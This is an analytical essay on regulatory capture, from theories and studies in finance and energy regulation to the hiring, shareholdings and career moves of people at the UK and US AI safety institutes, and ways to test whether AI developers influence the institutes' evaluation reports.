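Suppose an examiner lets a bank use its own model to measure risk. If she does it because she wants a job at the bank, that is material capture, and a better offer from somebody else might change her mind. If she already believed, before she met any bankers, that banks judge risk better than governments do, her decision reflects her ideology. If she has checked the model against ten years of losses and found it accurate, she is following the evidence, as she should. Cultural capture explains her decision only if she would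 have rejected the same model, with the same record, had it come from people she didn't know or admire.

Outsiders can rarely find out what a regulator would have done without the industry's influence. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak wrote that the hardest part of his paper was separating cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In *Incentives and Ideology* (2014), he observed that Alan Greenspan, who ran the Fed for most of the period before the 2008 financial crisis, shared a belief in lightly regulated markets with the Treasury officials Larry Summers and Tim Geithner. The presidents who appointed them held it too. An industry has little need to win over its regulators if voters have elected a president who will appoint people sympathetic to its views.

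Ideology and cultural capture can also work together. Financial firms pay for research and public relations that spread their ideas, and an official may adopt an idea partly because prestigious people hold it. Even a belief she held before joining her agency may have come from the industry's influence.

### Proof and intent

Kwak "completely" concedes that his theory is hard to prove. Regulatory decisions nearly always have several sufficient explanations, and nobody can rerun them with different bankers involved. His clearest example, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sued Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called ABACUS. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior Goldman executives as well, but colleagues opposed him. In an email, the head of the investigating team described the people the SEC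 typically charges as "good people who have done one bad thing".

The email is unusually direct evidence of sympathy, but it does not show where that sympathy came from or that the SEC would have charged the executives without it. Kwak acknowledges that the SEC might have lost the larger case.

Carpenter and Moss's definition creates another difficulty because it requires industry to intend the change and act to bring it about. Kwak thinks companies may deliberately cultivate their regulators, but he told ProMarket that cultural capture is "not conspiratorial" and is to some extent a side effect of ordinary business. Bankers who went to the same universities as their regulators have not done anything to capture them. If we dropped the requirement of intent, however, we might have to call an agency captured whenever it agreed with its industry. It seems better to keep the requirement and speak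 of cultural influence where nobody has shown that the industry set out to exploit these ties, though such influence may harm the public just as much as capture.

### How an old idea misled California's regulator

Rilinger's study shows how hard it can be to say who captured a regulator. California opened competitive electricity markets in 1998. From April 2000, power sellers could often drive up prices by withholding supply. Economists later blamed this behaviour for at least 59 percent of the price increases that summer. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversaw the markets, insisted until early 2001 that the main cause was a shortage of power, which was also what sellers such as Enron were telling it.

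Investigators found no evidence of favours between Enron and FERC, and FERC imposed price caps that Enron opposed. FERC also had information about the market, because California's market monitors had sent it detailed reports in 1998 that showed sellers raising prices. Rilinger therefore thinks that FERC had a worldview problem, in which regulators see the evidence but misunderstand it, rather than an information problem, in which they miss it.

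FERC's test for power over prices was based mainly on each seller's market share. Suppose ten companies can each supply 10 units of electricity. Each has only a tenth of the market, so the test would indicate plenty of competition. If customers need 85 units, they can do without any one company. But if they need 95, the other nine can supply only 90, so each company can charge whatever it likes for the last 5 units. Because demand for electricity changes by the hour, FERC's test would miss a small seller that had enormous power over prices in the afternoon and none at night.

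Rilinger traces this mistake to the "contract path", a legal fiction that electricity travels in a straight line from seller to buyer. The fiction encouraged FERC to think of electricity markets as ordinary markets, where buyers and sellers make separate deals. Utilities had persuaded FERC to adopt it in the 1980s because it gave them an advantage over independent power producers. By 2000 the same utilities had to buy power in the new markets, and the high prices drove some of them into bankruptcy.

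The utilities wanted cheaper transmission for themselves and surely did not intend to keep FERC from noticing the sellers who later ruined them. FERC was also to blame. It kept the contract path partly because it was convenient, and its commissioners, mostly lawyers, gave little attention to the agency's own economists, some of whom understood the problem. Still, the case is a good reason to ask where a regulator's methods came from as well as whom its officials have met lately. At AISI or CAISI, that would mean finding out who first decided what counts as a dangerous result.

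### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest banks in the United States, asked David Beim of Columbia University to investigate how well it had done so. In his internal report, quoted by ProMarket, Beim wrote that a number of people believed supervisors had shown "excessive deference" to banks and had therefore been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. Beim was reporting opinions collected just after a crisis, when everyone had reason to look for past mistakes. But the New York Fed had commissioned the report itself, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

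Carmen Segarra later joined the New York Fed as an examiner of its largest banks and lost her job soon afterwards. She sued, alleging that it had dismissed her for finding that Goldman Sachs had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded her colleagues, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica revealed the recordings. In one, her supervisor tries to change her mind about Goldman, asking, "Why do you have to say there's no policy?" The New York Fed rejected the criticism of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance.

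The recording is good evidence that a supervisor pressed an examiner to soften a finding about a bank. The supervisor's reasons are harder to establish. He may have thought that Goldman had a policy, but a poor one, in which case he and Segarra disagreed about the evidence. He may have wanted to avoid trouble with people he had to keep working with, which would fit Kwak's account of relationships. ProMarket judged that the officials did not seem to be acting out of material self-interest, but a recording of a meeting would be unlikely to reveal someone's hopes of a future job. To show that cultural capture had affected the New York Fed's judgement, we would want to know whether supervisors also questioned findings that favoured the banks.

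### Kwak's remedies

Kwak sees value in friendly contact between regulators and the companies they oversee, since it can help an agency learn what it needs to know. He suggests making former regulators wait longer before they lobby their old agencies, so that the two groups identify with each other less. Prosecuting bankers who had broken the law might reduce the prestige of finance. In his interview with ProMarket, he also recommended simpler laws. If Congress fixed the maximum size of a bank, for instance, examiners would make fewer judgements that bankers could influence.

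Other remedies would strengthen the industry's opponents. An official public advocate could represent consumers whenever an agency made a decision. Tripartism would give an independent organisation full access to the regulatory process and the power to enforce the rules itself. Regulators would then see the industry's critics as often as they saw its lobbyists. The critics would need steady funding, and they could also grow too close to the industry, so the proposal has several organisations compete for the role.

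Agencies could ask academics to review their work, but officials may ignore the reviews. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan said at the Fed's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the global financial system less stable. The Fed's vice chairman and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and the Fed did not change its policy.

Kwak also proposes that agencies hire people from more varied backgrounds and appoint devil's advocates to argue against the prevailing view, so that their colleagues have to defend it with evidence. Some experimental evidence supports this idea. When researchers made people playing opponents in a lawsuit list the weaknesses of their own case, the players became less biased and settled more easily. But Kwak admitted to ProMarket that he had no example of an agency successfully changing its decision-making in this way. Devil's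 advocates would also need protection from dismissal by the officials they contradicted, which Segarra lacked, whatever the real reason she was dismissed.

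## How capture is tested for, and what the studies found

The New York Fed recordings show a supervisor pressuring an examiner, but they do not prove that Goldman Sachs had captured its regulator. Proving that would require knowing what the Fed should have concluded about Goldman, whether it reached a milder conclusion, and whether Goldman caused the difference. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-editor David Moss developed a similar standard of proof.

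### Carpenter's standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss expect anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Describe what the public interest requires, in terms definite enough that somebody could show the description to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

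People disagree about what the public interest is, so even the first step is difficult. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the laws a legislature has passed. Suppose a law requires an agency to inspect every mine once a year, and the agency inspects half of them. The agency has plainly departed from the law, and we can then ask whether the mining companies contributed to that.

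This is less helpful with AISI, which ministers set up without an act of Parliament. A critic would have to propose a standard, such as reporting every serious danger the institute finds, whoever made the model. A developer might object that publishing a working attack would help criminals, and the critic would then have to allow some findings to stay secret. Carpenter and Moss welcome this kind of argument and insist only that the critic commit to a standard before accusing anyone of violating it.

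An agency can shift toward industry's interests by doing less. Stigler worried about rules that keep out competitors, but Carpenter and Moss think most recent complaints are about agencies that weaken rules or fail to enforce them, which they call corrosive capture. A testing institute is more exposed to this than to Stigler's kind, since it could drop an awkward test or understate an alarming result.

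Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard, including the proof of intent, to cultural capture. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition "exceptionally demanding", and they concede this. Their best case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, and even there they think nobody has fully proved that the airlines' actions were responsible.

They accept that they will miss some real cases, because they believe false accusations are more common. That is sensible for a scholar, but a legislator deciding whether CAISI should publish its reports can reasonably ask for safeguards against capture without first proving that it has happened.

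### Friendly contact and favourable decisions

An American telecommunications commissioner cast a pivotal vote for decisions that the industry liked, and about a year later left to become a vice-president of a company the agency regulated. The job may have been a reward, or the company may have hired the commissioner because it had always shared the commissioner's opinions or wanted someone who knew the rules well. Carpenter and Moss compare such cases to a murder in which the victim had quarrelled bitterly with his son a few days earlier. The quarrel gives the police a reason to question the son, but they could not convict him on that alone.

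Even an industry's own words can mislead as evidence of capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that as the Commission aged, it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. Testing his prediction would require studying the Commission's decisions.

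Inferring capture from who benefits is just as risky. After large American textile companies complied with limits on cotton dust in factories, they stopped asking the government to change the limits. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they had come to like the rules because the cost of complying would deter new competitors. That may be true, but American law is hard to change once it is in place, and the public may have supported the limits. Another economist, Roger Noll, pointed out that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find them.

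Industry may also want what the public needs, as Carpenter (2014) notes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*. Suppose AISI removes a paragraph from a report after Anthropic objects to it. The deletion alone would not show whether Anthropic talked the institute out of an accurate criticism or pointed out that the testers had misconfigured the model.

### Leniency or toughness

Researchers can get closer to proof by comparing many decisions by many officials. Several have done so to find out how officials are affected by hoping for a job in the industry they regulate, and economists have made opposite predictions about this.

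A lawyer at the SEC might want to join a firm that defends companies against the SEC. She could go easy on that firm's clients and hope it remembers the favour, which economists call rent seeking. Or she could win difficult cases to show her skill, which they call the human capital hypothesis. The firm may even prefer her to be tough, because companies that fear the SEC need expensive lawyers.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and two co-authors tested these predictions in "The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes" (2015). They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, the evidence favoured the human capital hypothesis, since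 lawyers' job prospects were associated with greater enforcement effort.

The study could only include cases that the SEC had brought. If an SEC lawyer favours a future employer by never suing its client, there is no case to examine. Such data would omit the senior Goldman executives whom James Kidney wanted to pursue over ABACUS, even though a critic would want to explain the decision not to pursue them.

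Patent examiners allow a better comparison, because they must decide every application that reaches them. In "From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?" (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann used US Patent and Trademark Office records to show that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also lenient toward other firms that might have hired them, and most lenient in years when firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that they were of lower quality and that the examiners had not merely recognised good applications.

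This is the strongest evidence of material capture in these studies. Friendship or shared beliefs alone do not easily explain it, because they would not change with a firm's hiring plans. But it applies to an official who makes many similar decisions, mostly out of public view, for applicants who know what they want from her.

In "The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation" (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large collection of published CVs to track the careers of American banking regulators. They found that more people moved in both directions between regulators and banks when enforcement was intense. If regulators earned bank jobs by being lenient, we might expect more of them to move to banks when enforcement was weak. The researchers preferred an explanation they called regulatory schooling, in which regulators learn complicated rules that banks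 will later pay them to understand. This gives regulators a reason to favour complicated rules, whether or not the rules are strict. But the study measured movements across whole workforces, so an individual examiner could still have done a favour for a particular bank without affecting the pattern much.

An AI evaluator could have an incentive to be tough on developers or lenient with them, depending on her job. Someone on AISI's red team builds a reputation by breaking models, and a developer that wants secure models has good reason to hire people who have broken its own, so toughness should help her career. A manager who decides how to word the conclusions, or whether to publish them, has less chance to show technical skill and more chance to earn a company's gratitude by being lenient. A study that averaged across both jobs might find no effect because the opposing incentives could cancel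 out.

### Sympathy for the industry

Dennis Veltrop and Jakob de Haan came closer to testing Kwak's theory than these three studies, none of which measured what officials thought. In "I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head" (2014), they surveyed Dutch financial supervisors about how strongly they identified with the financial sector. Supervisors who had worked in the sector longer tended to identify with it more, and those who identified with it more tended to perform their supervisory tasks less well.

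This is the pattern we would expect from cultural capture, and it could arise even if no supervisor hoped for a new job. But it is a correlation within one survey, and the poor performance may have come first, because a supervisor who is struggling at work may begin to feel closer to her old colleagues in banking. Poor performance also does not show that she was lenient toward a particular bank.

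In a study of Australian nursing-home inspectors, "In and Out of the Revolving Door" (1992), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite separated three attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes face in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. An inspector who had one of these attitudes was only slightly more likely to have the others. They concluded that capture depends largely on the situation and is not a fixed trait of certain officials.

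Their result makes sense if we picture an inspector who used to manage a nursing home. She may identify with managers and know how hard it is to find night staff, and for that very reason refuse to believe a manager who claims that a dirty ward was unavoidable. Former OpenAI employees might be similarly hard to fool. We therefore cannot use an evaluator's sympathy for a developer, or the time she worked there, to measure how she will judge its models.

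### Seventeen interviews about AI policy

Research on capture in AI policy relies on less direct evidence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked at American universities, research organisations and civil society groups. Two were current or former congressional staff, three came from organisations in the EU and one from a British think tank. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

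Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways in which industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which currently mattered most. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the answers into categories and agreed closely. They reported the following counts:

| Channel | Interviews naming it, of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
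| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers who need industry's money or computers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing it selectively |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from the prestige of executives and engineers |
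| Media capture | 7 | Influencing policy through news coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |

Several examples of agenda-setting are relevant to the work of a testing institute. The British expert described industry workshops that frame the question of which AI harms are most important. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to generated text and images lets companies avoid questions about police and military uses. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A technical institute is better equipped for such an argument than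 a congressional office, but it may also be slower to notice when the argument is about the wrong issue.

In the seven interviews that discussed status, experts mostly talked about politicians and company executives. One expert said that elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismiss outside experts as "old" and claim that the people who actually build AI are not afraid of it. That argument probably sways legislators more than evaluators who used to build AI. Hiring from developers could therefore make an institute's staff less easily impressed by them, even if it also makes the staff feel more like their colleagues.

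No interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance. The experts disagreed about the revolving door. Two thought it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to become one once governments passed binding rules. One of them compared AI to the young nuclear energy industry of the 1950s and thought the revolving door especially likely in AI, because there are few credible leaders on AI policy who are independent of industry and would not look for a job there after leaving government.

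Most of the experts interviewed did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from their paper. Their results also show how hard Carpenter's first step would be, because the experts proposed 14 different goals for regulation and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. More experts feared that capture would produce weak rules, or none, than feared that it would produce rules designed to exclude competitors, which came up in only three interviews.

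The counts measure how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much influence it has. Private threats are probably harder for an outsider to notice than a lobbying campaign. The interviewer's list may also have prompted people to mention channels they would not have thought of themselves. The interviews took place when AISI was about three months old, so they contain little about how a working institute treats the companies it tests.

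### A hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for capture in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss the news, and the team used their notes and earlier research to list 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

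The team then applied the list to 100 articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had built while discussing capture, and used them to check that the list worked. The other 75 came from Reuters. The researchers searched for news about AI policy around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They then filtered the results by words in the headlines and sampled from what remained.

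Two annotators read each article separately and recorded any mechanisms they found and the passages that supported them. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and agreed on an answer, or dropped the label if one of them still found the evidence too weak. In one case, an annotator had classed a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of a government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label.

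Such discussion can correct careless mistakes and sharpen vague definitions. But initial agreement was so low that we cannot assume another team would have reached the same labels.

The final count was 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common category was influence over knowledge and debate, which appeared in 55 articles and includes companies hyping technology, playing down risks and complaining of unfair treatment. Evasion of the law was the next most common, especially disregarding existing laws (17 percent) and interpreting them in contentious ways (14 percent). In 49 articles, the annotators also found arguments that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape.

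The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the experts collected but only 3 percent of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The experts were meeting to discuss capture, so they would naturally collect stories about lobbyists. The headline filter may also have affected the results, because it included the word "antitrust", and an article about antitrust is likely to describe a company accused of breaking the law.

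Many of the instances would also fail Carpenter's standard. A company that ignores privacy law has captured the regulator only if the regulator lets it off because of something the company did. A company's complaint about red tape is not capture if the government takes no notice of it.

One mechanism on the list, "government adopting industry framing", does resemble cognitive capture. It covers officials who repeat industry's position or consider no other. When a minister calls a safety rule a burden on innovation, a journalist can report the remark but usually cannot tell whether he took the phrase from a lobbyist or has long disliked regulation.

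Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs, although they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their list is a useful guide to what investigators should look for, but the frequencies describe what reporters covered and how two readers classified it. These frequencies provide very little information about AISI or CAISI, because Reuters would never learn that a junior evaluator there had changed employers or that someone had softened a sentence in an unpublished report.

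### A direct test

To find out whether developers influence an institute's findings, researchers would need the unpublished versions of those findings as well as the published ones. The most useful would be drafts of evaluation reports from before and after the developer commented on them. Independent readers could score how serious each draft makes the dangers sound, without knowing which came first or which company made the model. The institute would also have to record every change, who asked for it and on what evidence.

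Suppose developers request 100 changes, and the institute accepts 60. Reviewers find that 55 of those corrected real mistakes, while the other five toned down accurate statements. Those five deserve investigation, and the record would show whether a developer had pressed for them. Evidence that one had would satisfy what is usually the hardest part of Carpenter's standard, because it would connect the company's action to a change in the result.

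Reviewers would also need to look for mistakes that nobody corrected. A draft might contain ten errors that make a model seem more dangerous than it is and ten that make it seem safer than it is. If the developer reports only the first ten and the institute fixes them, the final report contains ten errors that all favour the company, even though every change was justified and no evaluator was lenient. Also showing drafts to a critic of the company would reduce this problem, if the critic could be trusted with the secrets in them.

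Researchers could also compare results by evaluators' past employers, for example by checking whether former OpenAI employees find fewer serious flaws in OpenAI's models than their colleagues do. The institute would have to assign evaluators at random, because otherwise it might give the former employees the hardest models, which they know best. It would also need many tests. CAISI had reported just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. If former employees of the developer led 20 of them and found serious flaws in 12, while other evaluators found serious flaws in 14 of another 20, the gap would be ten percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, since its standard error is about 15 points.

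An experiment would give a clearer answer with fewer models. Researchers could show evaluators records of a model's behaviour, change only the name of the company that supposedly made it, and ask for a danger rating from 0 to 10. With invented results, the averages might be:

| Evaluators | Record labelled "OpenAI" | Record labelled "Anthropic" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former OpenAI staff | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
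| Other staff | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 |

If former OpenAI staff rated the same behaviour as one point less dangerous when they thought OpenAI's model had produced it, and their colleagues did not, their knowledge of OpenAI's technology could not explain the difference, because the records would be identical. Evaluators might guess the experiment's purpose or recognise a model by its writing style, so the researchers would have to disguise both. A positive result would show favouritism toward a former employer, but not that OpenAI had encouraged it. That would fall short of capture by Carpenter's standard, though an institute would still want to correct it.

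If a company's former employees rate its models as safer in real evaluations, they may be right. Researchers could check by tracking the models after release. If users soon discover dangers that the evaluators saw and dismissed, the mild ratings were probably mistakes.

Someone independent would have to do this work. In his ProMarket essay, Carpenter supports a proposal for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, to investigate capture because they have the power to trace an industry's influence, but he worries that they are too busy. He is also wary of relying on universities, which take money from companies and governments. The same concern came up in ten of the 17 interviews on AI policy.

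Comparing evaluators with one another also cannot reveal a mistaken belief that they all share. If everyone at the institute believes that cyber attacks matter and that some other danger does not, former OpenAI employees and their colleagues will give the same ratings. To find such gaps, researchers would need the institute's records of tests that it considered and rejected, with the reasons. They could then ask people from outside the field, such as hospital safety inspectors and fraud investigators, which dangers they would test for, and see what the institute had left out.

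## Hiring between AI developers and the institutes

American patent examiners were lenient toward firms that might hire them, and Dutch supervisors who had worked longer in finance tended to identify more with the industry. Critics tend to call both problems the revolving door, and they often also worry about officials who own shares in the companies they oversee. A rule that fixes one of these problems can leave the others in place. For example, an engineer might leave OpenAI for AISI, keep her OpenAI shares and hope to return in two years. If AISI made her sell the shares, she would still have her friends at OpenAI and her plan to go back.

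| Link to a developer | Capture it could cause | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment from a developer | Cultural, through identity, status and friendship, which may lead to cognitive capture | Former employees rate the developer's models as safer than their colleagues do, on the same evidence |
| Shares held while in office | Material | The official makes decisions that raise the shares' value and that the evidence does not support |
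| Departure to a developer | Material before the official leaves, cultural afterwards | Leniency toward likely employers, or better access for former colleagues |

Departures from an institute to a developer can cause cultural capture because the staff who remain now deal with a friend at the company. They also come closer than recruitment to meeting Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires the industry to act with intent. A company acts intentionally when it offers an official a job, but usually not when its employee quits to join AISI.

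### Who works at AISI

Several of the most senior technical people at the AI Security Institute (AISI) came from developers. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment team at DeepMind before joining in April 2024. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. The institute says that Irving and its research director, Chris Summerfield, "collectively led teams" at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Irving's account covers both companies, so Summerfield must have led a team at Oxford, though the statement doesn't rule out that he also worked at a developer.

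Other AISI leaders came from outside the AI developers. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had worked at GCHQ, and the chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads the red team, studied at Harvard and then chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

The share of the wider staff that came from developers is harder to establish. The institute's website says its technical staff have experience in "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", and The New York Times describes employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Neither gives percentages, so former developer employees could make up a tenth of the staff or half of it.

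A breakdown would also have to show what jobs these people do. Ten former OpenAI employees scattered among 100 testers could probably do little to soften a report about OpenAI, but two could do a lot if one chose the tests and the other approved the conclusions. Until Leung stepped back, former developer employees held two of AISI's top technical posts, which probably mattered more than their share of the staff.

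### The first American institute

In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he did pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. He had since founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Any figure for how many institute staff came from developers will therefore depend on whether it counts all past employers or only the most recent, which for Christiano was a nonprofit.

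His colleagues came from more varied backgrounds. Axios (2024) reported that Rob Reich, a senior adviser, was on leave from Stanford University and that Mark Latonero, who ran international engagement, came from the White House science office. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had advised President Biden on economic policy. An official told TIME that she had worked on his executive order on AI from the beginning.

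Christiano's appointment caused a dispute over his association with effective altruism, not his time at OpenAI. VentureBeat, citing at least two anonymous sources, reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over the appointment. These sources are too few to show how many employees objected, but the episode suggests that an expert's beliefs can worry colleagues more than his former employer does.

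Having worked at a developer does not guarantee a job at an institute. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then replaced him while he was still completing his hiring paperwork, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

### Pay and the "tour of duty"

Apart from senior leaders, AISI staff earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that many of them had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who gave up $2 million a year, for example, would earn about $3.6 million less over two years at the top of AISI's pay scale.

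Accepting such a large pay cut is good evidence that recruits are sincere when they arrive and aren't joining the government to favour OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence of how they will act later. Some staff call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. An evaluator who plans to leave after two years may think about her next employer from the start. A developer can offer her ten times her salary, so the pay gap that makes her sincerity credible also makes a return to industry more valuable to her.

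Someone who has turned down $2 million is probably less interested in money than most people, so she should be harder to tempt. But her circumstances may change, and a developer can also offer more computing power and a chance to work on the newest models. To find out how often this matters, we would need to know how many AISI evaluators leave for developers, how long they worked at AISI, and which companies' models they tested there.

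### Ian Hogarth's investments

Ian Hogarth became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, in June 2023. He was an early investor in Anthropic and also held shares in Stability AI, which makes image generators, and in two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. All four companies fell within the Taskforce's scope, according to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology document that sets out the terms he agreed with the department's most senior civil servant.

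Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although the department considered it outside the Taskforce's scope. The agreement fixed the sale price at the value of the shares when he became chair in June 2023, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value, including any rise caused by his own actions.

This was expensive for Hogarth. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion, or 225 times as much. A $100,000 stake would have grown to $22.5 million, before dilution from new shares. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," Hogarth told the newspaper.

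He kept his shares in Stability AI but made arrangements to receive no personal financial gain from them. The department did not describe these arrangements, so outsiders have to take its word that they work.

Hogarth also agreed to take no part in the institute's purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest. He promised not to pass on non-public information to his outside interests. He kept his job as a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope. The terms exempt collective funds in which he is only a minority, passive investor, so he could keep a small indirect interest.

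These strict terms deal well with material capture through shares, but they can do little about cultural capture. Hogarth presumably invested in Anthropic because he thought well of the company and its founders, and selling the shares would not have changed his opinion. As a working investor, he also continues to meet people who build and fund AI companies, which may help him recruit for AISI and may also make him see the industry's problems as its investors do. Recusal works when someone can identify the decisions that affect a particular company, but it is much less useful against a general outlook that could influence every decision he makes.

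There is little sign that AISI has treated Anthropic leniently. The New York Times reported that AISI staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude. That counts against the idea that Hogarth protects his old investment, but a chair does not usually run the tests, and he could have more influence over which tests the institute funds.

The department's declaration covers only Hogarth. AI companies often pay employees partly in shares, so an evaluator recruited from a developer could have a similar conflict on a smaller scale. AISI could publish, without naming anyone, how many of its staff hold shares in companies it tests and whether it requires them to sell.

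### Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly is the clearest case of someone who led a government institute and then joined a company whose models it tested. She became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and left in February 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under her the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She now heads beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

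Anthropic may have hired Kelly for her knowledge of government, or simply because it thought she would do the job well. She left about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House, when a Biden appointee had reasons to look for other work. A critic could see the job as a reward for the agreement she made with Anthropic. But OpenAI reached an agreement too, and it is not obvious that being tested is a favour, since a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have preferred no agreement.

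Kelly's title does not suggest that she lobbies her old colleagues. To investigate the case properly, we would compare the terms the institute gave Anthropic with those it gave OpenAI, and find out when she and Anthropic first discussed a job. If the talks began after she left office, the hope of getting that particular job is a weak explanation for anything she did as director.

When Leung gave up her full-time posts, she became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office, which attributed the change to personal circumstances. She did not go to a developer, and a think tank cannot offer her much in return for leniency toward OpenAI.

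### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford helped build the Taskforce that became AISI and organise the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. He later advised the prime minister on AI and wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. When Anthropic hired him in 2026, he was chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk scientific research. ARIA does not test frontier models for the government, so his case mainly concerns how Britain handles conflicts of interest.

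Officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, as McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament. In August they agreed that he could do both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it. On 2 September the public learned that he had become Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America.

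Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". In the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment officials had made and how they would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

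Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September and announced it the next day. He wrote that he did not want his new role to become "a distraction" from the agency's work (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* found that both versions fit the facts, and noted that nobody had accused him of impropriety.

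ARIA also held a commercial licence for Anthropic's technology, along with licences from other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in the negotiations and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them separately with outside lawyers. If that is right, the licence was not a favour from Clifford. Recusal would still have been difficult, because ARIA buys AI and funds a great deal of research that uses it. A chair who stepped back from every decision involving AI would have had to leave much of his work to others, but if he stepped back only from decisions about Anthropic, he could still have influenced the market in which it competes.

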